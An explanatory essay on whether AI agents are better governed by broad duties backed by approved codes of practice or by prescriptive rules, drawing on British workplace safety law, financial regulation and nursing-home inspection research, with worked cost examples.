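# Codes of practice or prescriptive rules for AI agents: what the record of workplace safety law shows

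## How goal-setting safety law works

Goal-setting law sets a result or standard of care that a person must meet and lets that person choose how to meet it. Britain adopted this approach to workplace safety in 1974, and Australia and New Zealand later passed laws based on the same approach. Much of the practical detail is in approved codes of practice, which give guidance on how to meet a legal duty. A public authority approves these codes under a statute, and they have a defined effect in court. The main alternative is the prescriptive rule, which names a specific act, device, limit or ban, so that an inspector can identify a breach without weighing costs and risks.

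Lawmakers who want to control AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, could set broad duties and explain them in codes, or they could write prescriptive rules. Fifty years of workplace safety law can inform this choice with evidence on whether inspectors and courts can enforce codes, whether codes keep up with change, and whether small firms can follow them.

### What the Robens committee found

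In May 1970 Barbara Castle, then the minister for employment, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review British law on safety at work. It was the first inquiry to cover the whole subject rather than a single industry or topic. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (Lord Robens and colleagues, 1972), put the toll at about 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries a year. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in 1961–70. But the annual figures for all workplaces showed no clear trend over 1961–70, and the committee suspected that the old method had stopped producing gains.

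Lawmakers used to deal with one danger at a time, often after a disaster. By 1972 this had produced nine main groups of statutes, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, farms, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances and chemical emissions. Ministers had used powers in these statutes to make nearly 500 sets of detailed rules, called subordinate instruments, including 107 under the Factories Act since 1960.

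The first defect the committee named was "too much law". Its members thought that a mass of official rules taught managers and workers to treat safety as the inspectors' job, and they blamed apathy for more accidents than any other cause. They supported this psychological claim mostly with their own impressions from two years of visits and submissions.

The committee had firmer evidence that the rules were out of date and aimed at the wrong things. Regulations on felt-hat making from 1902 and on cutting files by hand from 1903 were still in force, and a set from 1921 covered an obsolete lead-making process. A new regulation under the Factories Act took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Most accidents involved no breach of the rules. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of 270 reportable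 accidents (19 per cent) to a clear breach of regulations. The committee said more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error.

The last complaint was about who was in charge. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work with local authorities, yet about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered. At Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks, fire officers thought the site might legally be a factory, which would make it the Factory Inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector was unsure whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, so he asked his superior. The question was still unsettled two weeks later, when the site exploded. The committee was careful not to blame the explosion on the legal uncertainty.

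The committee instead wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system". Parliament would pass a single statute that opened with the basic duties of employers and employees. Ministers would make fewer regulations, and only after they had fully explored a code of practice and found it inadequate. Some people the committee consulted feared that this would weaken control, since nobody could enforce a code directly. The members answered that inspectors should concentrate on the serious dangers and be able to rely on approved codes when they ordered an employer to fix a problem.

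The Robens Report still saw a use for prescriptive rules. After the Power Presses Regulations of 1965, reported accidents at the machines covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The report treats this as strong evidence for regulation in some circumstances, though it grants that nobody could prove the regulations caused the fall. It advises asking whether the problem and the remedy can be described precisely, and whether either is likely to change. Power presses do well on both tests, which may be why they are the report's best example of a rule that worked.

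### What the 1974 Act put in place

Parliament adopted the main points of this advice two years later. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty includes safe plant and systems of work, safe handling of articles and substances, training and supervision, safe premises with safe ways in and out, and a decent working environment. Employers must also write a safety policy, revise it and tell their staff about it. Section 3 extends the protection to others whom the business may put at risk, such as customers, passers-by and another firm's workers. Neither section names a particular machine, chemical or trade. Lawyers call anyone who owes such a duty the duty holder.

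Regulations sit beneath the general duties. The Secretary of State makes them under section 15, and they are legally binding. A regulation can be prescriptive or set a goal. Regulation 12 of the work equipment regulations of 1998, on which the appeal in *Whitehead v Trustees of the Chatsworth Settlement* depended, requires employers to prevent workers' exposure to certain hazards from equipment, and allows them to control it instead only where prevention is not reasonably practicable. Employers choose which measures to use.

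Approved codes are the next layer. Breaking one counts against a defendant in a prosecution but is not in itself an offence. Ordinary guidance is the last layer, and it lacks the codes' special standing in court.

Two new bodies ran the system. The Health and Safety Commission was set up in 1974 and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the inspecting body, in 1975, according to the History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. They merged in 2008 under the HSE's name, and the HSE shares enforcement with local authorities.

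Britain replaced its old safety rules gradually. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), a government-commissioned review, reports that 367 sets of regulations and 28 statutes were still in force when the Commission reviewed them in 1994. By 2011 HSE was responsible for about 200 regulations and 53 approved codes. Britain's record therefore doesn't prove that codes can replace rules, because it kept many rules alongside its codes.

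### How a code comes into being

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can draft a code of practice itself or approve all or part of a document written by somebody else, such as a trade association or a standards body. The code must give practical guidance on particular legal provisions, either the general duties or regulations.

Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and any others the Secretary of State tells it to consult. It must then get the Secretary of State's consent. HSE then issues a written notice that identifies the code, gives the date approval takes effect and lists the provisions the code covers, so an employer can find out exactly which duty a code explains. The same consultation and consent requirements apply when HSE revises a code or withdraws approval.

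Section 16 gives Parliament no vote at any of these steps. The Robens committee accepted that its plan meant some retreat from direct parliamentary control, and argued that Parliament had no time to examine most safety provisions anyway. The regulator decides the text of a code, and a minister can veto it. Outsiders can write the first draft. This helps when the expertise is in industry, but industry may prefer an undemanding code.

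### What "reasonably practicable" means

The general duties depend almost entirely on the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Its accepted meaning comes from a coal-mining case older than the Act, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards, his widow sued, and the Coal Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

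In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk trivial compared to the sacrifice. The test therefore favours safety, and the owner bears the burden of proof.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a metal press has a one in 100 chance each year of crushing its operator's hand, and a guard would remove that risk for the ten years that it lasts. If such an injury counts as a loss of £100,000, the benefit of the guard is

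10 years × 0.01 injuries a year × £100,000 = £10,000.

If the guard costs £3,000, the employer clearly has to fit it. If it costs £15,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because the cost is one and a half times the benefit. Under Asquith's test the employer would very probably still have to fit it, since that is hardly a gross disproportion. If it costs £1 million, a hundred times the benefit, the employer could refuse. No statute fixes the point between £15,000 and £1 million at which the employer may refuse.

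HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its own inspectors, gives two similarly extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.) HSE adds that the greater the initial risk, the more disproportionate the cost an employer may have to bear.

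In practice, few people do this calculation. HSE has already done much of the weighing by judging, after discussion with employers, unions and others, which measures are sufficient to satisfy the law. Its inspectors mostly compare what they find with these measures, known as recognised good practice. An employer who wants to do something different has to show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

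There is some doubt about whether the disproportion must be "gross". The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost hearing before 1990, and it depended partly on the Factories Act 1961. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, the ruling meant that the employer must show a disproportion but that it "need not be gross". The trade magazine SHP reports a speaker as saying that Lord Mance called the 1949 wording an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. On that view, the decision on the £15,000 guard becomes much closer. However, *Baker* arose under the older Act, and HSE still gives its inspectors the 1949 wording.

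### Four ways to write the same requirement

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter published in 2018 by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, classifies requirements in two ways. A requirement can command an action or a result, and it can target one cause of harm or the harm as a whole, which gives four forms. This scheme is better than the choice often presented between flexible codes and rigid rules. The table applies the four forms to the example of the hand in the press.

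| Form | What the employer must do | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Fit a fixed steel guard of a stated design to every press | Whether the guard is there |
| Performance-based rule | Stop hands reaching the tools while they close, by any method | Whether a test probe can get through |
| Management-based rule | Study how the press could injure someone, write a plan to prevent it, train staff and review the plan | The study, the plan and whether the firm keeps to it |
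| General duty | Keep the operator safe, so far as is reasonably practicable | Whether the employer left out a precaution it owed |

People use these everyday labels loosely. Some regulators say "performance-based" when they mean a duty to analyse and plan. The National Academies point out that such a duty is quite prescriptive, in the ordinary sense, about how managers must spend their time.

Even the plainly worded rule in the first row is open to argument. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep exposed and dangerous parts of machinery "securely fenced". In *Smithwick v. The National Coal Board* (1950), the Court of Appeal had to consider how to decide whether a part is dangerous, and whether that depends on what the owner could foresee.

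The other forms also have weaknesses. Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, notes that a performance-based rule depends on the regulator being able to measure the result, because otherwise a firm can meet the letter of the target and defeat its purpose. Under a management-based rule, a firm may produce the paperwork without changing anything on the shop floor. Coglianese describes general duties as typically a backstop to other kinds of rules, enforced through penalties after an accident.

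In Britain, by contrast, the general duty comes at the front of the Act and covers exposure to risk, so an employer can break it before anyone gets hurt. The Act also combines a general duty with a small management-based rule, the written safety policy in section 2.

HSE can also describe the steel guard of the first row in an approved code, in as much detail as it likes, while the general duty of the last row remains the law that binds the employer. The employer gets a definite instruction but can still meet the duty in another way. The British method consists of this combination, which is the part a legislator would copy.

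### AI agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as browsers, code, email or payments. A travel company might give an agent a customer's request, a company card and access to airline websites, and leave it to compare flights, book, pay and write to the customer. The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is whoever uses the agent in a business or service, here the travel company.

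One firm can both develop an agent and put it to use, but often these are separate firms, and each knows things the other does not. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the travel company knows the card's spending limit and whether anyone reads the emails before they go out. Safety law has dealt with a similar split. As Löfstedt notes, the 1974 Act gives responsibilities to designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers as well as to employers, so the maker of a press and the factory that runs it both answer for its safety.

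Suppose a legislator wants to prevent AI agents from spending customers' money without permission. The law could forbid an agent from making any payment above £200 unless a person confirms it. It could set a maximum rate of unauthorised payments in a standard test, or require the deployer to study how such payments might happen and plan against them. Or it could require both developer and deployer to protect customers from such losses so far as is reasonably practicable, with an approved code to explain what that involves. These options correspond to the four rows of the table, and the legislator faces the same trade-off between a rule that is easy to check and a duty that covers risks nobody foresaw.

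HSE's inspectors can usually decide what is reasonably practicable by looking at good practice. Where a new technology has no established good practice, HSE advises applying what practice there is and then going back to first principles, weighing the risk against the sacrifice. A century of accident records can supply the figures for a press, but a deployer that started using an AI agent last month may have no good estimate of how often it will go wrong, and the developer may have one only for conditions unlike the deployer's.

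## The case for goals backed by codes of practice

Supporters of goal-setting law argue that the firm creating a danger understands it best and should be responsible for it, and that a broad duty covers dangers nobody thought to write a rule about. They say a regulator can revise a code of practice without a new statute, and a firm with a better method can depart from the code. Some also argue that in complex, changing fields inspectors judge more consistently under a few broad standards than under many precise rules, a claim that sounds the least likely of these but has the most careful research behind it.

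### The firm knows more than the inspector

No government can afford to inspect every workplace properly, as the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, inspected 45 per cent of its members for breaches of federal rules. The following year the federal regulator inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association.

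Braithwaite's research programme had covered more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and many of his examples come from drug makers. At one American firm's Australian plant, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance.

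Company inspectors could also use methods that the state could not. One quality manager suspected that when a sample tested at 80 per cent strength, laboratory staff assumed the test was wrong and wrote down 100. The manager began slipping weak samples into the run to see who would report them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do. An executive at another firm said that its officers volunteered nothing to government inspectors but treated the company's own like family. Braithwaite doubted this. A production manager in Guatemala told him that the auditors from headquarters were "a pain in the ass". These are anecdotes, and the drug firms with such inspection teams were among the more reputable ones.

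There is also a moral argument that whoever profits from an activity and can change it should have to work out how to make it safe. If the law lists the precautions, a manager can take those and think no further about safety, which was the Robens committee's complaint about the old statutes.

Braithwaite himself recognized the main difficulty, which is that a firm that is better able to police itself may not want to. It will stop violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing, but it will commonly ignore advice that is expensive in the long run. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, adds in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) that if firms and regulators wanted the same things, there would be no reason to regulate. Defenders of goal-setting law reply that it does not depend on goodwill, because the duty binds the firm even though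 the firm chooses the means. An inspector can step in when the means are inadequate, but this safeguard depends on the quality of the inspectors.

### Hazards that nobody wrote a rule about

Black's best example of a broad duty in practice involves five traders in Citigroup's London office. They built a computer program that placed sell orders for a German government bond on several European markets at once. The orders covered more bonds than existed. The traders sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices for a large profit. At least one market closed, and the disruption to others lasted for days.

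No rule forbade this strategy because nobody had imagined it. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. The FSA relied on two general principles, which required firms to act with due care and diligence and to organise their affairs responsibly. Black says the FSA could not have acted if its rulebook had contained only specific prohibitions.

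A broad duty, such as a duty to act fairly or to keep workers safe, is also harder to evade than a precise target. British hospitals, for example, learned to game the government's performance targets.

The drawback of a broad duty is that a firm may learn what it requires only when the regulator enforces it. British firms had mis-sold personal pensions for years when the FSA's predecessor ordered them to review the sales. The regulator relied on broad requirements to know the customer and sell suitable products. Critics accused it of acting retrospectively, because it had done nothing while the sales were going on.

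A regulator can soften this by punishing only firms that were at fault. The FSA, for example, had to show fault before it imposed a penalty under a principle. A regulator can also publish its enforcement policies and practices, as Scott recommends in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*. British safety law is harsher on employers, who have to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. An approved code partly offsets this, since an employer can read in advance what the regulator regards as enough.

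The Citigroup case is a limited model, though, because the principles let the FSA punish the bank after the trades but did not prevent them.

### Changing a code and departing from it

Employers' basic duty stays the same when HSE revises an approved code, and it still applies to a new machine before the code covers it. The FSA similarly argued that principles, which frame requirements as outcomes, would last longer in a fast-moving market than prescriptive rules. It cut its money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group. Black calls this an easy cut, because the old rules mostly repeated either that guidance or existing legislation.

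Being free to depart from a code matters as much as being able to revise it quickly. Suppose a code for metal presses describes a steel guard, and an engineer then designs a light beam that stops the press whenever a hand crosses it. The employer can install the beam at once, provided that it controls the risk at least as well as the guard. If a rule required the steel guard, the employer would have to wait for an exemption or a new rule.

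Firms might not use this freedom, however. If they are unsure what enforcers will accept, they treat guidance as rules to be safe, which Black calls the compliance paradox. Consultants then spread the same systems from firm to firm. When the FSA pressed firms to treat customers fairly, some observers described an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive compliance models. The FSA also scattered its views on fairness across speeches, policy papers and other documents, and compliance officers searched every speech for hints of a change.

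Regulators can apply a principle as a more specific rule without publishing that rule. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify what share of a company's stock had to be available to the public, and the Exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10 per cent. The advisers who worked in that market knew this, but a newcomer could not have found it in the rules.

A supporter of codes can accept much of this. A firm that copies the code gets the certainty of a rule, and a firm with a better method can use it instead, which a rule would forbid. The unwritten 10 per cent threshold is an argument for codes, because a regulator can publish its working assumptions in a code. But a firm that departs from the code has to persuade an inspector, and perhaps a court, that its own method is as good, and many firms will decide that the argument isn't worth having.

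### Why broad standards can give more consistent answers

John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and principles* (2002) that in complex and changing fields, vague rules can produce more consistent decisions than precise ones. The reasoning is easiest to follow in an earlier study of nursing homes that he published with Valerie Braithwaite, *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995).

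In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which governments, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups had negotiated. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". The two researchers agreed at the time and did not believe inspectors could rate such things reliably.

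An independent rater then tested the consistency of the ratings in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria by working alongside the official team of two or three inspectors without discussing the standards with them. Both sides rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes before comparing notes and in 94 per cent afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

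American inspectors had more guidance but seemed to be far less consistent. Most of them had to check more than a thousand federal and state requirements. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams found 437 deficiencies between them and agreed on 8 per cent. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations the first had cited. The highest American rate of agreement, 58 per cent, came from 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts that both teams visited at the same time.

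Braithwaite and Braithwaite explain the difference using what they saw at 103 inspections in the two countries. Nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind. American inspectors formed an impression that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. They might find none, one or several, depending on how hard they looked. The team leader then marked the remaining rules as met, although nobody had checked them. One team thought a home's food was bad enough to call for a specialist, so it postponed the issue for two weeks and meanwhile recorded every dietary standard as met.

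An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards in turn, list the evidence for and against compliance with each, and go back for anything it had missed. It also had to explain its ratings to the home's managers. American legislators had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list increased it because inspectors could choose which rules to cite.

The raw percentages exaggerate the contrast, because they measure different things. Suppose two teams check 500 rules, each cites 20 breaches, and five of their citations coincide. Together they cite 35 different rules, and both cite 5 of those, or 14 per cent. They also give the same rating to 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent. The American research is closer to the first measure, and the Australian research is closer to the second.

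The researchers partly answer this point by showing that their raters and teams agreed no more often on "met" than on the two worse ratings. In a fairer comparison, from Wisconsin, professionals who judged homes on just 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78. A refined version of that measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with government inspectors' citations in 65 other homes. So it appears that Americans could also judge quality consistently with a short list, and that the official citations reflected something else.

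The Australian result depended on conditions that a legislator cannot take for granted. The standards were few, the people affected had negotiated them, and 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them. Even so, the researchers suspected that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently. They cite the American legal scholars Duncan Kennedy and Mark Kelman, who hold that a standard has no content until people agree through discussion on what it requires. Without that agreement, a broad standard means whatever the official in charge decides. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this and warn that standards would then lead to "unchecked domination".

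Their answer is to build the shared view through training and discussion, which takes time and a degree of trust. A UK Government report on goals-based and rules-based regulation also finds that the right approach for a field depends on factors that include the ability to develop shared understandings, the pace of innovation and the capabilities of the regulated firms. AI agents meet the condition in John Braithwaite's argument, because the field is complex and changing. But no course on a common set of standards has yet reached nine-tenths of the people who deploy them.

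### What happened to principles in finance

The most public trial of broad standards was in financial regulation. Before 2008 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted what it called principles-based regulation, built on eleven general principles for business. It also kept detailed rules, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argued that nobody can fairly describe a complex regulatory system as simply "rules-based" or "principles-based".

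Black responds by separating what is in the rulebook from how the regulator behaves. A regulator can enforce principles like a checklist, or apply detailed rules flexibly by discussing their purpose with firms, looking at results and raising penalties only when persuasion fails. British Columbia's securities regulator applied its detailed rules this way when the principles-based statute it had drafted never came into force. Trade associations and consultants may also help work out what the principles mean in practice.

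Black identifies seven paradoxes in this way of regulating. Besides hidden interpretations, confusing guidance and cautious copying, she describes an enforcement problem. Regulators have to punish breaches or nobody will take the principles seriously, but if they punish every slip, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. The method also depends on firms' compliance systems, which research suggests are the least developed of their internal controls. It is meant to encourage an ethical culture, yet it requires firms to treat compliance as risk management. It can also build trust between regulators and firms only where they already trust each other a good deal. In her view, detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems.

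The financial crisis discredited the label "principles-based regulation", as Black recounts in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA was meant to keep a "close and continuous" watch on the bank Northern Rock, but its supervision was remote and irregular. Lord Turner, the FSA's incoming chairman, told a parliamentary committee that regulators had trusted markets too much to correct themselves. They had checked that banks had procedures in place and left managers to make sensible decisions, while politicians pressed for lighter regulation.

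The FSA kept its eleven principles and changed its supervision. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 per cent and started to question large banks' business judgments. It also began interviewing candidates for influential posts. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 candidates.

Black blames the light touch largely on politics and on London's competition with New York for business. Well before the crash, the FSA had used a single principle, on treating customers fairly, to examine retail firms closely at every stage from product design to after-sales service. It did not supervise the soundness of the big banks in the same way. She suggests that one problem was arguably that the FSA "was not principles based enough".

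That defence is a little convenient, since supporters of almost any method can blame its failure on not applying it enough, but the enforcement figures give it some support. The share of FSA enforcement actions that rested on principles alone rose from 30 per cent in 2006–07 to 44 per cent in 2007–08, so the principles were not too vague to use. However, the approach needs extensive trust between regulators and firms, and Black thinks the loss of that trust may have ended the flexible style of supervision, though not necessarily the use of principles in rulebooks. She also points out that every major technique of financial regulation, including detailed rules, failed at least once in the crisis.

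Safety regulators can borrow from this history only with care, because the FSA could penalise firms itself, with little involvement from the courts, whereas HSE has had to prosecute firms to punish them formally.

### Making firms plan and prove

A regulator that cannot trust firms to manage their own risks can demand evidence. In 1982 Braithwaite proposed one way to do this, which he called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write rules for its own circumstances, and citizens' groups could comment on the draft. A public agency would then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would set up its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent and tough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. The government would still inspect firms that were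 too small to afford such a group.

Under Braithwaite's plan, a company that broke its approved rules would commit an offence, even though it had written them. In this respect, the plan is stricter than a British approved code. The legislature would set the minimum. For example, it might tell the mine safety agency to design its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

Braithwaite takes an economic argument for fitting the rules to the firm from Viscusi and Zeckhauser. When a standard becomes stricter, the cost of complying rises, and some firms decide to risk the penalty. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten equally dangerous factories would all obey a rule to halve their risk. The total reduction would equal the original risk of five factories. If the rule required an 80 per cent cut and four old factories ignored it, the other six would achieve 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the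 stricter rule would protect workers slightly less overall. An agency that approved rules firm by firm could require an 80 per cent cut from the six modern factories and 50 per cent from the four old ones, for a total of 6.8.

Bargaining with each company also gives industry many chances to win over the regulator. Critics have long made this point, as Parker (2021) recounts in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*. Braithwaite and the economist Ian Ayres later responded by proposing to bring public-interest groups into the negotiations, but this slows the process. Braithwaite cites American nuclear construction permits in 1973, which took an average of six months when only the applicant took part and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

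Britain adopted a related method for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak exploded on the North Sea platform, killing 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry report of 1990 recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its particular installation was safe enough. He also wanted goals to replace many of the detailed offshore regulations. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to get HSE's acceptance of a safety case before running an installation. The operator now had to show that it had found and controlled the major hazards, which previously an inspector might have had to discover.

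Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum want AI law to take a similar direction. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes management-based regulation, in which each firm plans against its own risks. They consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI, and a Society for Risk Analysis press release about the paper, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives the variety of AI systems as a reason. The leash in the title stands for control that allows movement, but a leash protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly, so they also call for human oversight.

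The travel company whose agent books flights might start its safety case with the claim that the agent will very rarely spend a customer's money without permission. The company could support this with the bank's limit on the card, the results of several thousand trial bookings, and a log of staff reviews of unusual payments. It would also have to argue that the trial bookings resembled real ones, including those in which a dishonest website tries to mislead the agent. This argument is probably the hardest to make, and a regulator should spend most of its time on it.

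Under any management-based rule, firms may produce paperwork instead of safety. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management could turn into technical routines that suit large technology companies and their experts but do too little to reduce harm. The FSA had a similar problem with banks, because it had checked their procedures without asking enough about the results. Its remedy was to test whether the procedures worked. An AI regulator could similarly run its own trials on an agent, which requires skilled staff and access to the system.

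In a paper described in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can forecast, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new uses of AI. She favours rules written for particular uses. Unforeseen harm is a weakness of safety cases, which cover only the hazards their writers thought of. Britain's offshore regime deals with this by keeping the general duties of the 1974 Act in force alongside the safety case. If an accepted case misses a hazard, the operator must still control it so far as is reasonably practicable.

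## The case for prescriptive rules

Supporters of prescriptive rules argue that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. A precise rule also makes a breach easy for an inspector, a worker or a rival firm to see, and it gives officials less room to treat two similar firms differently. But precise rules go out of date, and how much that matters depends on how often people use a rule and how long it lasts.

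### Knowing the law before acting

Law professor Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) cites two Oregon cases about vague standards. In one, the state's dental board had no grounds to revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct", because the statute did not define the phrase and no rule forbade what the dentist had done. In the other, a judge barred the liquor board from refusing more licences until it wrote rules explaining its "public interest" standard.

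British employers could make a similar complaint about the 1974 Act, because an employer that departs from an approved code can't know exactly what counts as a criminal offence.

In the 1970s the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, repeatedly urged regulators to publish the standards they were already using. For example, it wanted the securities regulator to put into rules the tests its staff applied when firms asked informally whether they had to register. The London Stock Exchange's unwritten 10 per cent threshold was the same kind of problem. Supporters of codes and supporters of rules would both want the regulator to publish such tests, but they disagree over whether a published test should bind everyone. A binding test would give firms certainty, which small firms in particular often ask for.

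### Inspection that needs less judgement

Suppose the law forbids AI agents to pay out more than £200 unless a person confirms the payment. An inspector who visits the travel company needs only the payment records, which show whether a person confirmed each payment above the limit. The company can also build the limit into the agent's card. Under a general duty, the inspector would have to ask how often the agent goes wrong, what further checks would cost and whether the company should have known it needed them.

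Diver expects lawmakers to prefer precise wording for offences that people can easily hide, such as transporting hazardous chemicals unsafely or taking too many fish. If officials can prove a breach cheaply, fewer people will spend money trying to avoid the rule. An AI agent's actions may be just as hard to monitor, since it can make thousands of small decisions that no person sees.

Precise wording also helps an agency control its own staff. Inspectors work far from their supervisors, so written instructions have to replace much of the direct supervision. Diver thinks this is why American workplace safety and tax law, which both depend on large, scattered staffs, tend to use very precise rules. Of four federal agencies whose penalties he had studied, the mine safety agency had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting fines.

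An inspector who decides what is reasonably practicable has something to bargain with. A factory manager might offer to repaint the floor markings at once if the inspector doesn't insist on an expensive guard, while a different inspector might insist on the guard at a competitor's factory. If a rule requires the guard, an inspector can still ignore its absence, but any worker on the shop floor can see the breach. Diver argues that clear rules also promote equal treatment because they define which people are in the same position and separate the result from the official's personality. He adds that clarity alone is worth little, since a rule that barred anyone whose surname ended in a vowel from flying aircraft would be perfectly clear.

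The research on nursing homes is a problem for this argument, because the long American list of rules increased inspectors' discretion. But the research can't show how inspectors would have behaved with a short list of precise rules. Supporters of rules should conclude that the list has to stay short, which is difficult when every new accident produces a demand for another rule.

### What a rule costs over its lifetime

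In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to create, because somebody has to do the research in advance, but standards cost more to use, because firms have to guess at their meaning and officials have to work it out case by case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

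A simple version of the comparison needs four quantities. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead of the standard, *n* the number of cases a year, and *L* the number of years before the rule goes out of date. The rule is cheaper overall when

*n* × *L* × *s* > *W*.

A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, including inspections, trials and a firm's own decisions.

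As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rule about payments by AI agents costs £2 million more to write than a broad duty. Deciding a case costs £200 under the rule and £700 under the duty, so the rule saves £500 a time, and there are 1,000 cases a year. If the rule lasts ten years, it saves

1,000 × 10 × £500 = £5 million,

which is £3 million more than it cost. If agents change so quickly that the rule lasts only two years, it saves £1 million and loses £1 million overall. The rule has to last four years to break even. Under the old Factories Act, a new regulation took five years on average just to become law.

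A larger number of cases can reverse the answer again. With 20,000 cases a year, the same rule would recover its cost in about ten weeks, well within a life of two years. So rapid change is not a decisive argument against rules for AI. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the cost of a detailed rule about training them is hard to recover. Far more businesses may deploy agents, and a rule about payments could be worth writing for them even if it needed replacing every two years.

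This version of the formula assumes that the rule and the standard lead to equally good decisions. If the rule's mistakes cost *e* more per case than the standard's, the saving falls from *s* to *s* − *e*. In the example, if the rule's extra mistakes cost more than £500 a case on average, more cases only increase the loss, so no number of cases can make the rule worthwhile.

An approved code falls between the two. The regulator pays to write it in advance, as it would for a rule, and saves money on firms that follow it, but firms that choose another method must still be judged individually. If nearly every firm follows the code, it costs about as much as a rule, and its remaining advantage is that an exceptional firm can use a better method.

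### Retiring pilots at sixty

Diver breaks precision into three qualities, which are useful for thinking about the mistakes. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear and generally accepted meaning for the people it covers. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without much difficulty, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training replacements. Diver compares three wordings of such a rule.

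| Wording | Transparency | Accessibility | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after a sixtieth birthday | High | High | Poor: it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some dangerous ones |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Low | Short, but it hides a complicated inquiry | Good on paper, uneven in use |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on fall within set tables | High | Low | Possibly good |

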